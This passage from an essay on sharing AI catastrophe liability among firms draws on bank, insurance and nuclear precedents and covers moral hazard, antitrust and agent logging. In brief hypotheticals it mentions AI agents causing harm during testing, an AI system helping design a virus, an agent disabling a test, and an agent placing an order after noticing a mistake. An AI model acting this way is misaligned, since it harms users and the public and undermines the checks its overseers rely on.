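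Some catastrophes would still be too large for the companies to cover. Friedman mentions estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The three firms could pay $180 billion between them, which covers the first but only about 1 per cent of the second. A catastrophe caused by AI might also reduce the value of all AI companies just when they had to pay.

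### Does sharing the bill make firms careless?

People tend to take more risks when somebody else bears part of the cost, which economists call moral hazard. Friedman's main answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other firms pay nothing until the responsible firm has paid all it can. This preserves the responsible firm's incentive to take precautions. If the other firms instead took over after the first $10 billion, Cedar would save only $50 million a year from the safety measure, half as much as before.

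Friedman isn't sure that the threshold is always desirable, because a bankrupt firm might have been close to an important safety advance, or a less careful company might buy its assets. The alternatives include a fixed sum and a decision by a public authority, with the others' payments treated as loans that the responsible firm must repay.

Even with an exhaustion threshold, sharing liability could weaken pressure from outside the firm. A hospital might refuse to use Cedar's systems if it knew that Cedar couldn't pay for a serious accident. Once Alder and Birch guarantee the damages, the hospital has less reason to check whether Cedar could pay.

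Friedman's other reply is that moral hazard would make firms watch each other more closely. Watching helps if firms can stop a reckless competitor, but otherwise they just pay for the damage it causes. Moral hazard also exists without the scheme, because victims bear whatever a bankrupt firm can't pay.

The risk formula may be a bigger problem. If Alder halved its score to 25, its bill for Cedar's catastrophe would fall from $60 billion to $45 billion. Alder could do this by using less computing power, but better safety testing wouldn't lower its score if the formula didn't include testing. Friedman takes as a model the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and bases its charges partly on examiners' ratings. A formula for AI firms would need similar ratings to reward careful firms as well as small ones.

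### Banks, insurers and nuclear plants

Several industries have shared losses in a similar way, under very different arrangements for inspection.

| Scheme | Who could inspect | Who could expel or close a member | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana and Ohio banks | Boards made up mostly of members' representatives | The same boards | No member failed in Indiana, and few did in Ohio |
| New York Safety Fund | State commissioners | The state, through the courts | Failures in 1840–42 exhausted the fund |
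| Insurance guaranty funds | State regulators | State regulators | Policyholders get paid, but some insurers took more risks |
| US nuclear operators | Federal regulator and an industry body | The regulator can close a plant; the industry body can suspend a member | No accident has required shared payments |

Before the Civil War, Indiana's member banks had to cover the debts of any that failed. A board with a representative from each bank could inspect the books, limit lending and close a bank. Ohio adopted a similar system in 1845. During the panic of 1857, its board arranged for stronger banks to help weaker ones. The groups were small, with at most about 20 banks in Indiana and 40 in Ohio.

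New York's scheme, founded in 1829, had more than 90 members at its peak. Each bank paid half a per cent of its capital into a fund each year until it had contributed 3 per cent, and owed more only if the fund needed replenishing. A bank therefore lost little when another failed. It also had no authority to prevent the failure. From 1838, banks could also avoid the fund by operating under a different law.

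The economic historian Charles Calomiris attributes the better record of the Indiana and Ohio systems to their mutual liability and the members' power to police each other. The comparison fits the theory that members need both a large stake and some control, but it covers only a few states. Indiana's banks also had a near monopoly, so they had valuable businesses to protect.

Friedman's proposal is modelled on insurance guaranty funds. When an insurer fails, the others in the state pay its policyholders, usually up to a fixed limit. Each insurer typically owes at most about 2 per cent of its premiums in a year, and many recover part of that through higher prices or lower taxes. The state inspects the insurers. In 1997, the economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that insurers owned by shareholders made riskier investments after states introduced these funds, while insurers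 owned by their policyholders did not. The other insurers contribute only after the failed one has paid out everything it has, but this exhaustion threshold didn't prevent the riskier investments.

American nuclear operators offer the closest parallel. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Operators also inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which uses staff from across the industry. The Institute discusses its ratings with company executives but does not publish them. The operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

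The institute can't close a plant, but it can put pressure on managers. In 1987, the federal regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but it had not improved. After the shutdown, the institute sharply criticised the company's senior management, and the top executives soon left. The institute's inspections had found the problem, but the regulator's power to close the plant seems to have made the company act.

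The timing casts some doubt on Friedman's argument. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, but operators founded the institute only in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. Their shared reputation may therefore have mattered more than the shared payments. No American plant has had a comparable accident since, but stricter regulation and better equipment probably helped too.

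### Could AI firms watch each other?

Most nuclear operators served separate regions, so an inspector from another company was seldom a competitor. AI firms compete directly and keep their training methods secret. They can test each other's public models, but a dangerous system may do harm before release. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate about who should be responsible for harm that AI agents cause during testing. Alder can't prevent such an incident at Cedar if Alder doesn't know the system exists.

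An independent body could inspect unreleased models and tell competitors only whether a firm met agreed standards. This would protect trade secrets, but the body would need access to training records and the authority to stop a dangerous test. A government agency could do the same job without shared liability. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for frontier AI and urges regulation that lets government or neutral experts investigate and reduce risks in advance.

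Competition law also limits what firms can agree to. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American antitrust law, which usually weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. That seems plausible for agreements to share safety tools or pay for joint audits. An agreement to delay new models is more doubtful, because it restricts what customers can buy.

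In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept the claim that competition itself was harmful as a defence. Friedman suggests writing an explicit antitrust exemption into the law that creates the scheme. The exemption could cover safety tests and incident reports but not prices or release dates, but then the firms couldn't use it to agree to slow down.

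### Hidden causes and closed doors

Shared liability gives companies, like agents, a reason to hide violations. Under an exhaustion threshold, however, Alder and Birch have no financial reason to hide an incident that Cedar can pay for on its own, because they lose nothing from it. Learning about it early might also help them prevent something worse.

That changes after a catastrophe, when the firms may be able to hide the cause even if they can't hide the damage. If a new virus spreads and nobody can prove that Cedar's system helped to design it, Alder and Birch save $90 billion. The firms that know most about AI would then have a reason to help Cedar defend itself. An investigator would have to secure the records quickly and rely on experts who don't work for any of the firms.

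Established firms could also use shared liability to keep out newcomers. Suppose a fourth firm can pay only $1 billion. If it caused the same catastrophe, the established firms would have to cover the other $109 billion. That gives them a good reason to exclude it, but they would also benefit from one fewer competitor, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which motive mattered more.

If the law decides who belongs to the scheme, members can't shut anyone out, but they also lose the power that made Indiana's board effective. As a compromise, members could demand an inspection or a temporary halt, and a regulator would make the final decision. A newcomer could also buy insurance for part of the damage. Firms outside the country are harder to include, and strict rules might lead companies to move risky work abroad, much as New York's banks could avoid the Safety Fund by operating under another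 law.

### What reaches the agents?

None of this gives an agent anything to lose. Alder will reduce its risk as cheaply as it can, which may not involve having agents check each other.

Friedman's scheme is especially remote from the agents' daily work because it applies only when damage exceeds what a large company can pay. A disabled test in an online shop will almost never cause that much damage. Ordinary joint and several liability has more influence on this work because it also covers smaller losses.

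In the clinic example, Z could have its agent check every order against the patient's records before placing it. The agent could also refuse to work with partners that don't keep logs, and report suspicious requests to a human. Z's liability would then lead to mutual monitoring between agents, even if Z's agent knew nothing about it.

Liability could also encourage Z to keep fewer records, since a log might be evidence that its agent noticed the mistake and placed the order anyway. The European Union's directive partly addresses this by letting courts presume a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. But a company can't disclose a log it never kept, so the rule works best if the law also requires agents to record their handoffs.
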